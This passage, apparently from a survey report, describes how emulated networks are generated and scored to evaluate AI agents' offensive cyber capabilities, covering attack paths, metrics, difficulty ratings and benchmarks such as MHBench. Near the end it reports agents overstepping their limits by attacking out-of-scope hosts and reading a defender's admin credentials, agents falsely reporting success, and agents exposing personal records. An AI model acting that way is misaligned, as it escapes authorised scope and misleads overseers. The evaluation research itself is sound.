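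The tests for forbidden connections are essential. The seven hosts have 42 possible one-way connections between them, of which the policy allows 16 and forbids 26. If a designer tested only the 16, a network with no firewall would pass, and an agent could go straight from the web server to the database server. ScenarioForge tries only representative forbidden sources, so it could still miss a single wrong rule.

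Acosta and colleagues built 226 scenarios with 5 to 27 network nodes and one to ten steps. All 226 passed every stage, from construction to checks on the running network. This was partly because the team limited the catalogue to entries that had already passed validation, left out ten that needed outside online services, and fixed several faults in the CORE emulator, on which the scenarios run.

More importantly, the checks did not include the full attack. ScenarioForge can solve some steps on hosts made for its challenges, such as logging in with a key found earlier. For the 457 of 867 steps that rely on a published vulnerability, it confirms that the service is running and the necessary files are in place, but leaves the exploitation to a participant. The 226 passes are therefore more comparable to RangeFactory's 190 than to its 120. The gap between two such counts may well be smaller for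 ScenarioForge, because only 42 of the scenarios require access through another host, which is where many runtime conflicts arise.

Acosta and colleagues also tested how well ScenarioForge turns requests into networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote 50 requests of increasing complexity, which together asked for 160 checkable features, such as a specific number of hosts or a firewall. The researchers gave these requests to ScenarioForge with two models, and to GPT-5.6 Sol without ScenarioForge but with increasing help.

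| Method | Networks that loaded | Requested features present |
|---|---|---|
| ScenarioForge with Qwen3.8, a small open-weight model | 50 of 50 | 160 of 160 |
| ScenarioForge with GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 of 50 | 160 of 160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone, request only | 4 of 50 | 88 of 160 |
| With an example file | 28 of 50 | 136 of 160 |
| Also with permitted host and service names | 38 of 50 | 139 of 160 |
| Also with firewall vocabulary | 38 of 50 | 146 of 160 |
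| Also with guidance on containers | 41 of 50 | 147 of 160 |

The small model did as well as the large one inside ScenarioForge, so the surrounding code clearly matters a great deal, though it is less clear which part of the code is responsible. The model working alone had no catalogue, no error messages and no chance to correct a file. Repeated repair made a large difference in the AgentCyTE experiments, so it might explain much of the gap here too. With GPT-5.6 Sol, ScenarioForge also used about 13 times as many tokens as the most heavily assisted direct method.

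"Loaded" is also a weak standard, because it means only that CORE accepted the file and created a non-empty network, without starting any machines. When the team started ScenarioForge's 100 networks, 46 of the 50 made with Qwen3.8 and 47 of the 50 made with GPT-5.6 Sol passed on the first try. One of the seven failures passed on a rerun, and the other six passed after the team substituted resources. The team switched off the challenge sequences for this experiment, so it provides no evidence about attack paths.

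### Background hosts

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists as an open problem how to tell whether a generated range has any substance beyond a correct structure. A range with only an attack path would pass all the checks above, but an agent could solve it without deciding where to look.

Liu and colleagues had six security experts build their eight ranges by hand. Each range has 15 to 23 hosts, three to six of them on an attack chain. In total, 43 of the 156 hosts are on a chain and the other 113 are decoys. In failed runs, agents often spent many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have prioritized hosts with promising services or credentials.

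How much work background hosts add for an agent depends on their position as well as their number. For a rough estimate, suppose an agent can reach n hosts, only one of them is useful, and nothing distinguishes it from the others. Trying them in random order takes (n + 1)/2 attempts on average. From the application server in the example network, the agent can reach three office machines and the database server, so it needs 2.5 attempts on average. With 39 office machines it would need 20.5. The office machines add no work while the agent is still on the web server, because it cannot reach them from there.

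Real agents do better than this if something reveals which host is useful. In the example network, the name of a database service would probably be enough. In a generated range, the clue may come from how the range was built. For example, if the vulnerable hosts all run old software and the background hosts all run current versions, an agent can find the path by reading version numbers.

RangeFactory builds four networks around each attack chain, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible nodes. The capability check does not cover the background hosts, so it cannot detect a shortcut through them. A designer can reduce the risk of a shortcut by giving background hosts no useful credentials and no access to deeper subnets, but an experienced attacker may then learn to ignore them.

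Data on a host can also serve as background. In one of Liu and colleagues' ranges, the agent has to take over a company wiki, find credentials that lead to a code repository, and read the source code there to find a flaw in another application. The agents took over the wiki but did not search it systematically. The wiki tests searching only if it has enough ordinary pages, because any agent that opened a single-page wiki would find the credentials.

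### Accounts and permissions

In many company networks, the attack path runs mostly through accounts. *AEGIS* describes the CIDeX 2025 exercise network, which includes Active Directory and runs Windows on 37 of its 41 computers. An attacker who takes over a machine in such a network can steal the credentials of people logged on to it and use them wherever those people have rights. Configuring these hosts therefore means generating a directory of users, groups, permissions and login sessions that are consistent with one another.

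Game of Active Directory (GOAD) is a common, ready-made test lab. According to *PentestJudge* (2025), it has many common weaknesses and five target machines in several domains, which are sets of accounts and machines under one administration. *Cochise* (2026) compares GOAD to the network of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company. With a minimal scaffold, two frontier models each took over all three of GOAD's domains in three of five runs, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

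One way to get a more complex directory is to copy a real one. SpecterOps' *LudusHound* (2025) presents a tool that builds a working lab from data collected at a real company by BloodHound, a program that maps attack paths in Active Directory. The lab reproduces the company's groups, permissions and misconfigurations. But few companies would let an evaluator publish a map of their weaknesses, so public ranges need synthetic directories.

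*ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) generates a directory from Microsoft's recommended design, which sorts accounts and machines into tiers. The top tier controls the whole directory, the next contains business servers, and the lowest contains ordinary staff and their computers. The program creates departments, groups, users and computers, gives administrators rights over their own tier and those below it, and adds login sessions that follow the tier rules.

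It then breaks the rules at two configurable rates. The first is how often a highly privileged user is logged on to a lower-tier machine, where an attacker could steal their credentials. The second is how often an ordinary user has rights on a higher-tier machine. On the example network, a database administrator logged on to an office machine would be a violation of the first kind, and would turn that machine from a background host into part of a possible attack path.

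Nguyen and colleagues compared the generated directory with a real university's directory, which has about 30,000 users. At a secure setting, about 0.02% of ordinary users in the generated directory, or roughly six in 30,000, had an attack path to full control, close to the university's figure. In both directories, more than 80% of the shortest attack paths ran through a few choke points. Two older generators, DBCreator and ADSimulator, assign permissions at random, and no single point in their directories carried more than about 40% of the paths.

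Login sessions match less well. Most people at the university use one or two machines, while a few use ten or more. ADSynth draws each user's number of sessions at random up to a cap, so with a cap of 20 the average would be about ten. The extra sessions might not open more routes to the top tier, but they would leave far more credentials for an attacker to steal on ordinary machines. The comparison covers only one university, and the authors could adjust the cap and the misconfiguration rates.

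ADSynth outputs a graph, but an agent in an emulated range needs a running directory. BadBlood, a set of scripts, fills a live Active Directory domain with users, groups, computers and permissions, according to its description on SourceForge. Each run produces a different result, so an evaluator who wants to give two models the same network has to save a copy of the first. Because the permissions are random, the evaluator would also have to search them for unintended paths. The computers it adds are only directory entries, so an agent that tries to connect to one will get no answer unless the designer also builds the machine.

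Logins also change over the day, while generators such as DBCreator and ADSimulator produce a single snapshot. To study decoys, *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) replaced the generated sessions with login events recorded on real networks and assigned them to the synthetic users at random. This makes the timing of logins realistic, but not which users log on to which machines. In an emulated range, a script would have to perform the logins to create sessions for the attacker to exploit.

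### Consistent company data

Accounts are more convincing when they match the rest of the company's data. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) and *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) describe similar generators for testing agents on business software. Each generator first builds one graph of all the facts about a fictional company, starting with the staff, their managers and their hire dates. It adds customer records and other business data later, so that they can refer to people already in the graph. It then fills every simulated system from this graph.

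The graph deliberately includes flaws, such as duplicate customer records, because real company data has them. The Era by Eon generator also creates contractors and service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people. Unlike BadBlood, the generator is deterministic, so it can reproduce the same company exactly.

Neither generator was designed for attack ranges, but the approach would suit attack ranges too. On the example network, the person who wrote a document stored on an office machine could be the one whose account has rights on the application server, and an agent could work this out from the staff list. The designer would still have to plant the credentials for the attack path and make sure no other document or mailbox contains them by accident.

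## Goals, starting information and scoring

A range with a working attack path still needs a goal, a starting point for the agent and a way to score the run. On the example network, the goal is to read one record on the database server. Designers can choose other kinds of goal, and each kind needs its own check.

| Goal | Example | How a program can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve data | Read the record on the database server | The agent submits a random token planted in the record |
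| Control a named host | Gain administrator rights on the application server | A marker file appears in a folder that only an administrator can write to |
| Take over the domain | Control every account in the company's Active Directory | The agent submits a secret that only a domain administrator can read |
| Compromise as many hosts as possible | Take any of the seven hosts | The verifier counts the hosts that contain a marker file |

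*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the first two kinds of goal in MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks. In 10 networks the agent has to copy out data, and in the other 30 it has to gain full administrator rights on key hosts. AISI's Zero Energy uses the third kind, with the administrator's password hash as the token.

The evaluator should generate a new token for every run, so an agent cannot know it from training or from an earlier attempt. The token should also exist in only one place. If the backup server held a copy of the record, a correct token would no longer prove that the agent had reached the database server.

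Liu and colleagues use the fourth kind of goal. Their agents leave a marker in a temporary folder to show that they control an ordinary account, or in an administrator's folder to show full control. The verifier checks every host for these markers at intervals. According to the prompt, ordinary access to many hosts usually scores better than full control of one. Under that rule, an agent on the example network would score better by taking the three office machines than by taking the database server.

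### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Agents often claim things that did not happen. For example, attack scripts reported success on Kampakis and colleagues' network, which was probably unsolvable. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student pilot at Stanford, Ho gave four models half an hour on each of two targets with a combined 21 known weaknesses. Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3 reported many findings, but only one of Gemini's and two of Qwen's matched a known weakness. Part of the mismatch may come from the software that split the reports into separate findings.

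A verifier should therefore check the range itself, as RangeFactory's does. For each objective, Jiang and colleagues specify who must act on which target and what must change there.

Verifiers can also miss real successes. For example, an agent that takes over a host but doesn't leave a marker gets no credit. In their separate tests on web applications, Liu and colleagues first check that an attack had a real effect, such as revealing a random string from the database. They then check that the agent attacked the same page as the reference solution, so it doesn't get credit for a different flaw of the same type. If an agent finds a real flaw missing from the reference list, a person has to confirm it.

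### The attack graph

To score progress short of the final goal, an evaluator needs a list of what an attacker could achieve along the way. An attack graph G = (S, A, S₀, Sg) provides this list, where S is the set of states an attacker can reach, A is the set of actions that lead from one state to another, S₀ is the set of starting states and Sg is the set of goal states. Singer and colleagues wrote reference solutions from such a graph and used them to sort their agents' actions into relevant and irrelevant.

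The example network has these states:

- s₀: can connect to the website
- s₁: can run commands on the web server
- s₂: has the password for the application server
- s₃: has an ordinary account on the application server
- s₄: is an administrator there, and so has the database login
- s₅: has the record
- s₆, s₇, s₈: controls the first, second or third office machine

Five actions lead from s₀ to s₅. If an administrator of the application server can also log in to the office machines, this adds three actions that start at s₄ and lead to dead ends. S then has nine states and A has eight actions, with S₀ = {s₀} and Sg = {s₅}.

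For scoring, it is easiest to treat each state as a milestone that the agent keeps once it has reached it. If V is the set of states reached in a run, three metrics follow:

- Full success means that V contains every goal state.
- Partial success means that V contains at least one goal state, but not all of them.
- State coverage is |V \ S₀| / |S \ S₀|, the share of states reached, leaving out the start so that an agent that does nothing scores zero.

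An agent can partly succeed only when it has several goals. MHBench networks have between 2 and 48 critical assets, and Singer and colleagues count a network as a success if the agent gets at least one of them in at least one of five attempts. By this generous standard, their system succeeded on 37 of 40 networks, but it got every asset on only 9, even with its five attempts pooled. Jiang and colleagues use "partial progress" differently, for a run that meets at least one intermediate objective but misses the final one.

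### One run under every metric

An agent might compromise the web server, then the application server, become an administrator there, and run out of turns before it uses the database login.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | The agent did not reach s₅ | No |
| Partial success | The agent reached no goal state | No |
| State coverage | 4 of 8 states | 50% |
| Path progress | 2 of 3 compromises | 67% |
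| Counted steps | 4 of 5 actions on the path | 80% |
| Hosts compromised | 2 of 7 hosts | 29% |
| Time | From first to last turn | 50 minutes |
| Cost | Turns used and model fees | 140 turns, $6 |

The same run scores from 0 to 80%, depending on the scoring method. State coverage has the most obvious flaw, because it gives credit for steps that don't lead to the goal. If the agent had also taken over the three office machines, its coverage would have risen to 88%, but the agent would have been no closer to the record.

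Counted steps avoid this, but they depend on how finely the designer divides the path. Path progress divides the path by host, so it can miss advances. An agent with an ordinary account on the application server has completed three of the five steps, but its path progress is still one third because the second compromise isn't complete until the agent escalates its privileges. The word "step" is also used in two senses. AISI's 32 steps are things the agent has to achieve, while the 500 steps that Liu and colleagues allow per run are a budget.

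Averages over many runs hide something else. For a path of length m, average path progress equals

(share of runs that complete hop 1 + … + share that complete hop m) / m

where a hop is one compromise on the path. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 completed the first, second and third hops in 73.8%, 64.2% and 55.7% of runs, which gives an average progress of 64.6%. Very different sets of hop rates can produce the same average, so it is better to publish all of them.

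The choice of score can change which model looks more capable. Suppose two models each make ten runs on the example network. The first reads the record in three runs and fails at the website in the other seven, so it has 30% end-to-end success and 30% path progress. The second takes over the web and application servers every time but never reads the record, so it has 0% success and 67% progress. The first is more dangerous when working alone. But the second may be more useful to a criminal who can do the last step by hand, and a small improvement could raise its end-to-end success from 0% to nearly 100%.

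### Rankings on real data

Liu and colleagues' results for their eight network ranges show the same problem. The agents in this table received only the entry addresses. The paper gives cost in millions, presumably of tokens. The last column divides that cost by the average number of targets taken, assuming 41 targets in total, the number that fits the published percentages.

| Model | First attempt | Average of three | Any of three | Tokens per run (millions) | Tokens per target taken (millions) |
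|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% | 37 | 23 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 22 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% | 18 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 40 | 52 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% | 18 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% | 20 | 32 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest success rate on every measure. Qwen is second on the first attempt, and Claude is second on the other two measures. DeepSeek is last on the first attempt and fourth on average. GPT-5.5 uses more tokens per run than every model except Claude, but the fewest per target taken. Some of the gaps in success rate amount to only a few targets, such as Qwen's eight to Claude's five on the first attempt.

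A run can also cost little because the model stopped early. Of the four models that Jiang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Luna made the fewest tool calls, with a median of 86, and had the lowest success rate because it tended to stop early on difficult attacks. Cost per success is therefore more informative than cost per run.

Papers also disagree about how to score refusals. Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which Claude declined to attack for safety reasons, whereas Jiang and colleagues count refusals as failures. If a model succeeds in 6 of 20 runs and refuses in 4, its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 37.5% if they are left out. Counting them as failures makes sense when measuring what someone could do with the model as released. To measure the model's underlying skill, it is better to leave them out or use a version that does not refuse. In either case, failures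 of the range itself should not count against the model, and Jiang and colleagues rerun those attempts.

### What the agent knows at the start

Both of these benchmarks have three levels of starting information.

| Level | The agent receives | The agent still has to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Entry address and goal | Map the network, choose hosts, find weaknesses, exploit them, move between hosts |
| 1 | Also the network topology | Choose hosts, find weaknesses, exploit them, move between hosts |
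| 2 | Also the known weaknesses | Exploit the weaknesses and move between hosts |

Level 0 tests the whole attack. Comparing levels 0 and 1 shows how much mapping the network held the agent back, and comparing levels 1 and 2 shows how much finding weaknesses did. Level 2 comes closest to isolating exploitation and movement. In both benchmarks, knowing the topology helped agents much less than knowing the weaknesses did.

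Level 2 adds several kinds of information at once, so the second comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them. Jiang and colleagues also include the services on each target and any required credentials, and Liu and colleagues may include the locations of leaked credentials. On the example network, an agent that starts with the application server's password does not need to read the configuration file. If it also starts with the database login, it can skip the escalation, and the path shrinks from five steps to three. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that naming a published vulnerability may help a model mostly because the model remembers it from training.

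Even at level 0, Liu and colleagues give the agent hints in the prompt. They warn that some entry points may be decoys, name tools for reaching the inner subnets, and recommend an order of work. An agent told only to break in would probably do worse, so comparing level 0 scores from different benchmarks requires reading the prompts first.

### Repeated attempts

Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators also report what happens over several. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, defines pass@k as the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, p. If p is the same every time, then

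pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 30% success rate, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.7³, or about 34%, so pass@3 is about 66%.

This formula works for one range if the evaluator resets the network and the agent keeps no memory between attempts. It can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many ranges. Suppose an agent always solves three ranges out of ten and never solves the other seven. Its pass@1 and pass@3 are both 30%. In the table above, GPT-5.5's average of 31.7% would give a pass@3 of 68% if all targets were equally hard, but the observed figure was 43.9%. There must have been many targets that it could rarely or never solve.

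If an evaluator has n runs on one range and c of them succeeded, a better estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the estimate for pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%.

Papers label success rates differently. Liu and colleagues use "Pass@3 (Avg.)" for the average success rate of single attempts, which is an estimate of pass@1. Their "Pass@3 (Max)" is the usual pass@3, calculated separately for each target. It can combine a host taken in the first attempt with another taken in the third, so GPT-5.5 may have scored 43.9% without taking that share of the targets in any single attempt.

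Pass@k is a reasonable measure of the threat from an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but pass@1 is more accurate if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

### Irregular's scenarios and difficulty scores

The metrics described so far count all steps or hosts equally and give little information about why an agent failed. Irregular, which sells evaluations, has published its approach to both problems.

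Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* presents a private benchmark based on real incidents. The company works out which decisions the attackers faced and turns them into an attack tree, a diagram that branches into alternative routes to a goal and lists the conditions for each step. It then builds a new network around the tree. A test can cover a single task, one branch of the tree, or a whole campaign with several possible routes. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, or meeting recordings that contain a credential.

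Irregular records how runs fail, for instance when an agent chooses the wrong branch, loses track of earlier information, or acts as if it were in a state it could not have reached. This could be much more useful than recording only that a run failed. But the company gives no formulas for measures such as "cumulative reasoning drift", and it describes its tools for tracking errors over long runs as coarse. Keeping the scenarios private prevents models from memorising them but also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Irregular also has a commercial interest in arguing that existing benchmarks are inadequate.

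Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a way to rate how hard a scenario is for people. The authors of a scenario assign the rating before any model attempts it, so it measures the test and not the model. It covers six capabilities:

- finding vulnerabilities
- developing exploits
- gathering intelligence
- avoiding detection
- deceiving people
- planning and coordinating the operation

The authors rate each step from 0 to 10 on the first five, using written descriptions of what each number means. If the ratings are c₁ to c₅, the score for the step is

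ln(exp(c₁) + … + exp(c₅) − 4)

The hardest capability dominates. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets 3.2 overall, while two ratings of 3.0 give 3.7. The same formula combines the scores of n steps, s₁ to sₙ, and planning adds up to two points at the end:

planning / 5 + ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) − (n − 1))

If the five steps on the example network each score 2.0 and planning also scores 2.0, the total is 3.9, which is at the top of the range that Irregular considers easy for a newcomer. A score of 4.0 or higher requires an experienced researcher, 7.0 or higher requires an expert, and 9.0 or higher requires one of the best experts.

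Each score can be read as the logarithm of the effort a step takes, and the formula as adding up that effort. Doubling the number of equal steps therefore adds only about 0.7 points. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step imitation of the Russian espionage group APT29, the hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole scenario scores 5.4, so a scenario made up entirely of easy steps is rated medium. By the same arithmetic, sixty medium steps of 5.0 would score 9.1 before planning, even though no step required an expert. Because the total doesn't distinguish long scenarios from hard ones, Irregular also reports the score for each step.

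The scale doesn't translate directly into a model's chance of success, because models and people find different things hard. Irregular calls it subjective and has a second person review the ratings. The scale may be most useful for showing whether an agent that completed 80% of the steps finished the hard ones or only the easy ones.

### Damage and actions outside the scope

An agent can reach the goal and crash half the network on the way. Ho measures this separately from what the agent finds. Every 20 seconds, a program checks whether the target still works for a normal user, and

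availability = checks passed / all checks

A 30-minute run has 90 checks. If an agent on the example network brought the website down for five minutes, 15 checks would fail and availability would be 83%.

A second score covers other kinds of harm. Each harmful event adds to a weighted total L, and the score is 1 / (1 + L). The harmful events were views of personal data or credentials on Ho's business website, and unsafe changes to the controls on the other target, a simulated water-treatment plant.

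The models that found the most weaknesses also did the most harm. Claude Haiku found 8 of the 10 known weaknesses in the plant, but plant availability fell to 17% and the model made one unsafe change. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of the 11 weaknesses on the website and kept it running, but exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeat views. Gemini and Qwen found almost no weaknesses and caused no recorded harm. Each model had only one run on each target, so these results demonstrate the method but don't rank the models.

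The counts are also easier to interpret than the combined harm score. Runs with no recorded violation scored 0.69 instead of 1, which implies that L was already 0.45. The unsafe change at the plant lowered the score only to 0.61, while the exposed records lowered it almost to zero, although few people would consider reading customer records so much worse than endangering a water supply.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed that when their agent could not get into its intended targets, it began attacking the defending agent's machine, the management network and the platform that hosted the range. In one experiment it read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator credentials for every managed machine. An agent with such credentials could take over hosts and leave valid markers on them without following any attack path. The verifier would then record a success that is not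 evidence of how the agent would do against a real company.

On the example network, the evaluator could define the scope as the seven hosts, and block and log any attempt to connect elsewhere. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that agents need the same explicit rules about scope as human testers. The evaluator should still report the number of violations separately and state whether the agent's success depended on them. Subtracting points for damage or scope violations would make a reckless agent look less capable, even though a real attacker may not mind the damage and has no authorised scope to respect.

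## Action spaces and small simulated networks

The action space is the set of moves an agent can make in a range, so it largely determines which skills a score reflects. Evaluators use three main kinds. In a simulator, the agent picks from a fixed list of moves, such as scanning a subnet or attacking a service. In some emulated ranges, it picks high-level actions, such as moving to a named host, and software translates them into commands on real machines. In others, it can type any command into a full command line.

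| | Fixed list of moves | High-level actions | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The hosts, services and data found so far, as a list or a row of numbers | A short result for each action, and answers to queries about the network | The raw text that each program prints |
| What it chooses | One move and its target | A task and its target | Every command, word for word |
| What can go wrong | Moves in the wrong order, or repeated moves | A poor plan, or a task that the software cannot carry out | All planning errors, plus wrong tools, typing mistakes, lost connections and forgotten passwords |
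| Skill measured | Choosing targets and the order of attack | Planning an attack with tools that work | Planning, using tools, exploiting weaknesses and keeping track, all at once |

A model that can plan an attack but cannot operate attack tools may succeed when it chooses from a fixed list of actions and fail at a command line.

### One step in three forms

Suppose the agent on the example network controls the web server and has read the configuration file. The next step is to use the password in that file to get onto the application server.

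With a fixed list of actions, the agent picks "log in to the application server from the web server", and the simulator marks the application server as controlled. The agent does not type the password, and no login takes place.

With high-level actions, the agent asks to move to the application server. The software looks up which hosts the agent controls and which credentials it has collected, connects from the web server, and sets up a reliable way to run later commands on the new host. The login happens on a real machine, but the agent's decision is no harder than in the simulator.

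At a command line, the agent has to remember the password and the account it belongs to. It has to work out that its own machine cannot reach the application server, and send the login through the web server. It then has to tell from the output that the login worked, and keep the connection open for the next step. If it mistypes the password, it may conclude that the password is out of date and abandon the only route to the database.

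### Four small simulators

NASim, CyberBattleSim, CybORG and NetSecGame are well-known simulators with fixed lists of moves. Researchers built them mainly for reinforcement learning, so each also has a state and a numerical reward.

| Simulator | State | Attacker's moves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASim | For each host: whether the attacker has found it, can reach it and controls it, and what it runs | Scan, exploit a service, escalate privileges | Value of newly controlled hosts, minus the cost of each move |
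| CyberBattleSim | A graph of machines, their weaknesses and the credentials found so far | Exploit a local or remote weakness, or log in with a found credential | Value of the machines taken, minus costs |
| CybORG | Hosts in several subnets and the attacker's access to each, mostly hidden from the attacker | Discover, scan and exploit hosts, escalate privileges, disrupt a host | Depends on the scenario; often the defender's score with the sign reversed |
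| NetSecGame | Known networks, hosts, services, data and firewall blocks, and which hosts the attacker controls | Scan a network, find services, exploit a service, find data, copy data out | 100 for success, −1 per move, −10 for failure |

The simulators also differ in how much they reveal to the agent. In NetSecGame, the agent sees only what it has discovered. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that CyberBattleSim often gives learning agents a short list of numbers that includes facts about the whole network. This makes the task easier because the agent doesn't have to discover those facts by exploring.

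Even a small simulated network has a huge number of states. Lukáš and colleagues use a NetSecGame scenario with 11 hosts, 4 networks, 13 services, 5 pieces of data and 20 pairs of hosts that a firewall could block. If each host can be unknown, known or controlled, and everything else is either present in the agent's knowledge or absent, there are

3¹¹ × 2¹³⁺⁵⁺⁴⁺²⁰ ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁷

states. The list of moves is much shorter. With N hosts, M networks, S services and D pieces of data, it has

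NM + 2N² + NS + N²D

entries, because every move names a source host and most also name a target. That comes to 1,034 in their scenario. The example network has 11 services and one record worth taking, so with the attacker's own machine as an eighth host there would be 24 + 128 + 88 + 64 = 304 moves. Most of them are impossible at any given moment, since the agent can only use hosts and services it already knows about. A command line has no such list, and almost everything that an agent could type there would achieve nothing.

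An agent in NetSecGame earns no positive reward until it has finished the whole attack, which slows learning by trial and error. Researchers therefore often add smaller rewards for intermediate steps. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, trained an attacker in CybORG with 0.5 points for scanning a host, 5 for gaining access to one and 3 for gaining full rights. Like state coverage, the total of such rewards counts detours, so it is useful for training but a poor measure of how far an attack got.

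An agent trained in a simulator can sometimes work outside it. CybORG has a second mode that runs on virtual machines, and NASimEmu, an extension of NASim, lets researchers train an agent in simulation and deploy it in an emulated network. In both cases, software has to translate each simulated action into real commands, so the agent's fixed list of actions becomes a set of high-level actions.

### Changing only the addresses

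In March 2026, Lukáš and colleagues tested how well different attackers cope with new network addresses, the smallest change a generator can make. They gave one NetSecGame company six sets of addresses and kept the layout, services, firewall rules and goal the same. Agents that needed training practised on five of the sets and were then tested on the sixth.

The company has a subnet of five client machines and another of five servers. The agent starts on a random client and has 100 moves to find specific data on a server and copy it to a machine on the internet. The highest possible score is 95, for a win in five moves, so the agent apparently needs to take over only one further host. The attack is much shorter than the one on the example network.

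One of the three families of agents, the traditional learners, estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring and chooses the move with the highest estimate. Of the two types in this family, DQN works from twelve numbers that describe the source, the target and the attacker's progress, while DDQN passes the whole state, including addresses, through a text encoder.

A second family of agents has a mechanism for handling new networks. The conceptual agent replaces each address with a description, such as "a host with remote login open", and learns which moves to make on hosts of that kind. MAML and Reptile are meta-learning methods, which train an agent to adapt quickly. Lukáš and colleagues let the agents trained with these two methods practise on the sixth set of addresses before the test.

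The third family uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In the simpler version, called ReAct, the model reads the current state, the rules and its last ten moves, reasons about them and picks a move. It has no training in the game. In LLM-BERT, the other version, gpt-oss-120b only analyses the situation, and small models fine-tuned on ReAct's earlier games pick the move.

| Agent | Training episodes | Wins on the sixth set | Average moves |
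|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | None | 6% | 98 |
| DQN, two versions | 5,000 | 2–3% | 98–99 |
| DDQN with text encoder | Until it stopped improving | 0% | 100 |
| Reptile | 100,000, plus practice on the sixth set | 3% | 99 |
| MAML | 100,000, plus practice on the sixth set | 40% | 85 |
| Conceptual agent | 331,000 | 66% | 67 |
| LLM-BERT | Fine-tuned on recorded games | 52% | 58 |
| ReAct | None | 95% | 31 |

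Lukáš and colleagues conclude that agents fail when they tie what they learn to particular addresses. DDQN would be the clearest case, but the paper's results for it conflict. The researchers report that it won every game on the five training sets and none on the sixth, and that its encoder placed identical situations far apart if the addresses differed. Elsewhere in the paper, they give its win rate on a familiar set as zero, which, if right, means the agent had failed to learn.

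The DQN results are also hard to explain this way. The twelve numbers contain no addresses, so new addresses should have made no difference. Yet the two versions won 25% and 35% of games when trained and tested on the same set, and only 2–3% on the new one. Something else must have changed, perhaps the switch from training on one set to training on five. The best support for the paper's conclusion is probably the conceptual agent, which never learns from addresses. It did far better than the other agents that had not practiced on the sixth set, except the language models.

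ReAct's result is strong, but the comparison is unequal because the model starts with general knowledge of how networks and attacks work and uses far more computing power per move. It won 250 of 263 games. In 12 of the 13 losses, it used up its allowance of invalid moves, so even an agent choosing from a fixed menu can fail for reasons that have little to do with planning. Lukáš and colleagues read the reported spread of ±22 points as a sign that the agent is erratic, but any agent that wins 95% of the time has that spread across individual games. The uncertainty in the win rate itself is only about 1.3 points.

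Some evidence suggests that addresses affect the language model too. In the games collected for fine-tuning, it won 142 with one set of training addresses and 199 with another. The paper does not state whether it played equally often with each set, but if it did, that is a large difference between logically identical networks. A single unseen set of addresses is therefore weak evidence for the 95% figure.

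The experiment implies that a generator's new addresses are more useful for testing some agents than others. They can make an old network almost unrecognisable to an agent trained on a few examples, but a language model that reads what each host does can mostly carry on as before.

### MHBench and Incalmo

Choosing from a fixed list of actions in a simulator does not show whether a language model can attack real machines. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested this in MHBench, which then consisted of ten emulated networks of 25 to 50 hosts. One imitated the network in the 2017 Equifax breach, in which attackers broke into web servers, found passwords there and used them to reach 48 databases. Another was based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The networks had no active defences, and the researchers ran each system five times on each network.

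Working from a command line, none of the six models in the first version of the study finished an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied out any files, according to Anthropic. With a translation layer called Incalmo, models took every target in five of the ten networks and at least one target in four others.

Incalmo gives the model five actions: scan a network, move to another host, escalate privileges, search a host for information, and copy data out. The model writes short programs that combine these actions. One program can, for example, request a scan of every known subnet. Ordinary software, without a language model, then carries out each action. To move to a host, the software looks for a route, finds a matching attack in a library and runs it. To copy data out, it works out a path back to the attacker's machine.

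Three further services help the model and the software keep track of the attack. The first is a database of everything discovered so far, which the model can query. The second works out possible attack paths from that database. The third maintains control of the hosts already taken, so the agent doesn't have to break in again each time it runs something.

Singer and colleagues describe a run by Claude Sonnet 4 on the Equifax network. The model scanned the outer subnet and took over a web server that turned out to be a dead end. It then took over a second web server, searched it and found login details for the databases. It used these to move to all the databases and copied the data out through a web server. The model made each of these decisions, including the switch to the second server, but it did not have to write an attack or find a route for the data.

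A later version of the study used newer models and got similar results. The best models at the command line were Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between them they took at least one target in only two of the ten networks. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's reasoning models because the models' safeguards blocked the attacks. These results may therefore understate what the strongest models of 2025 could do.

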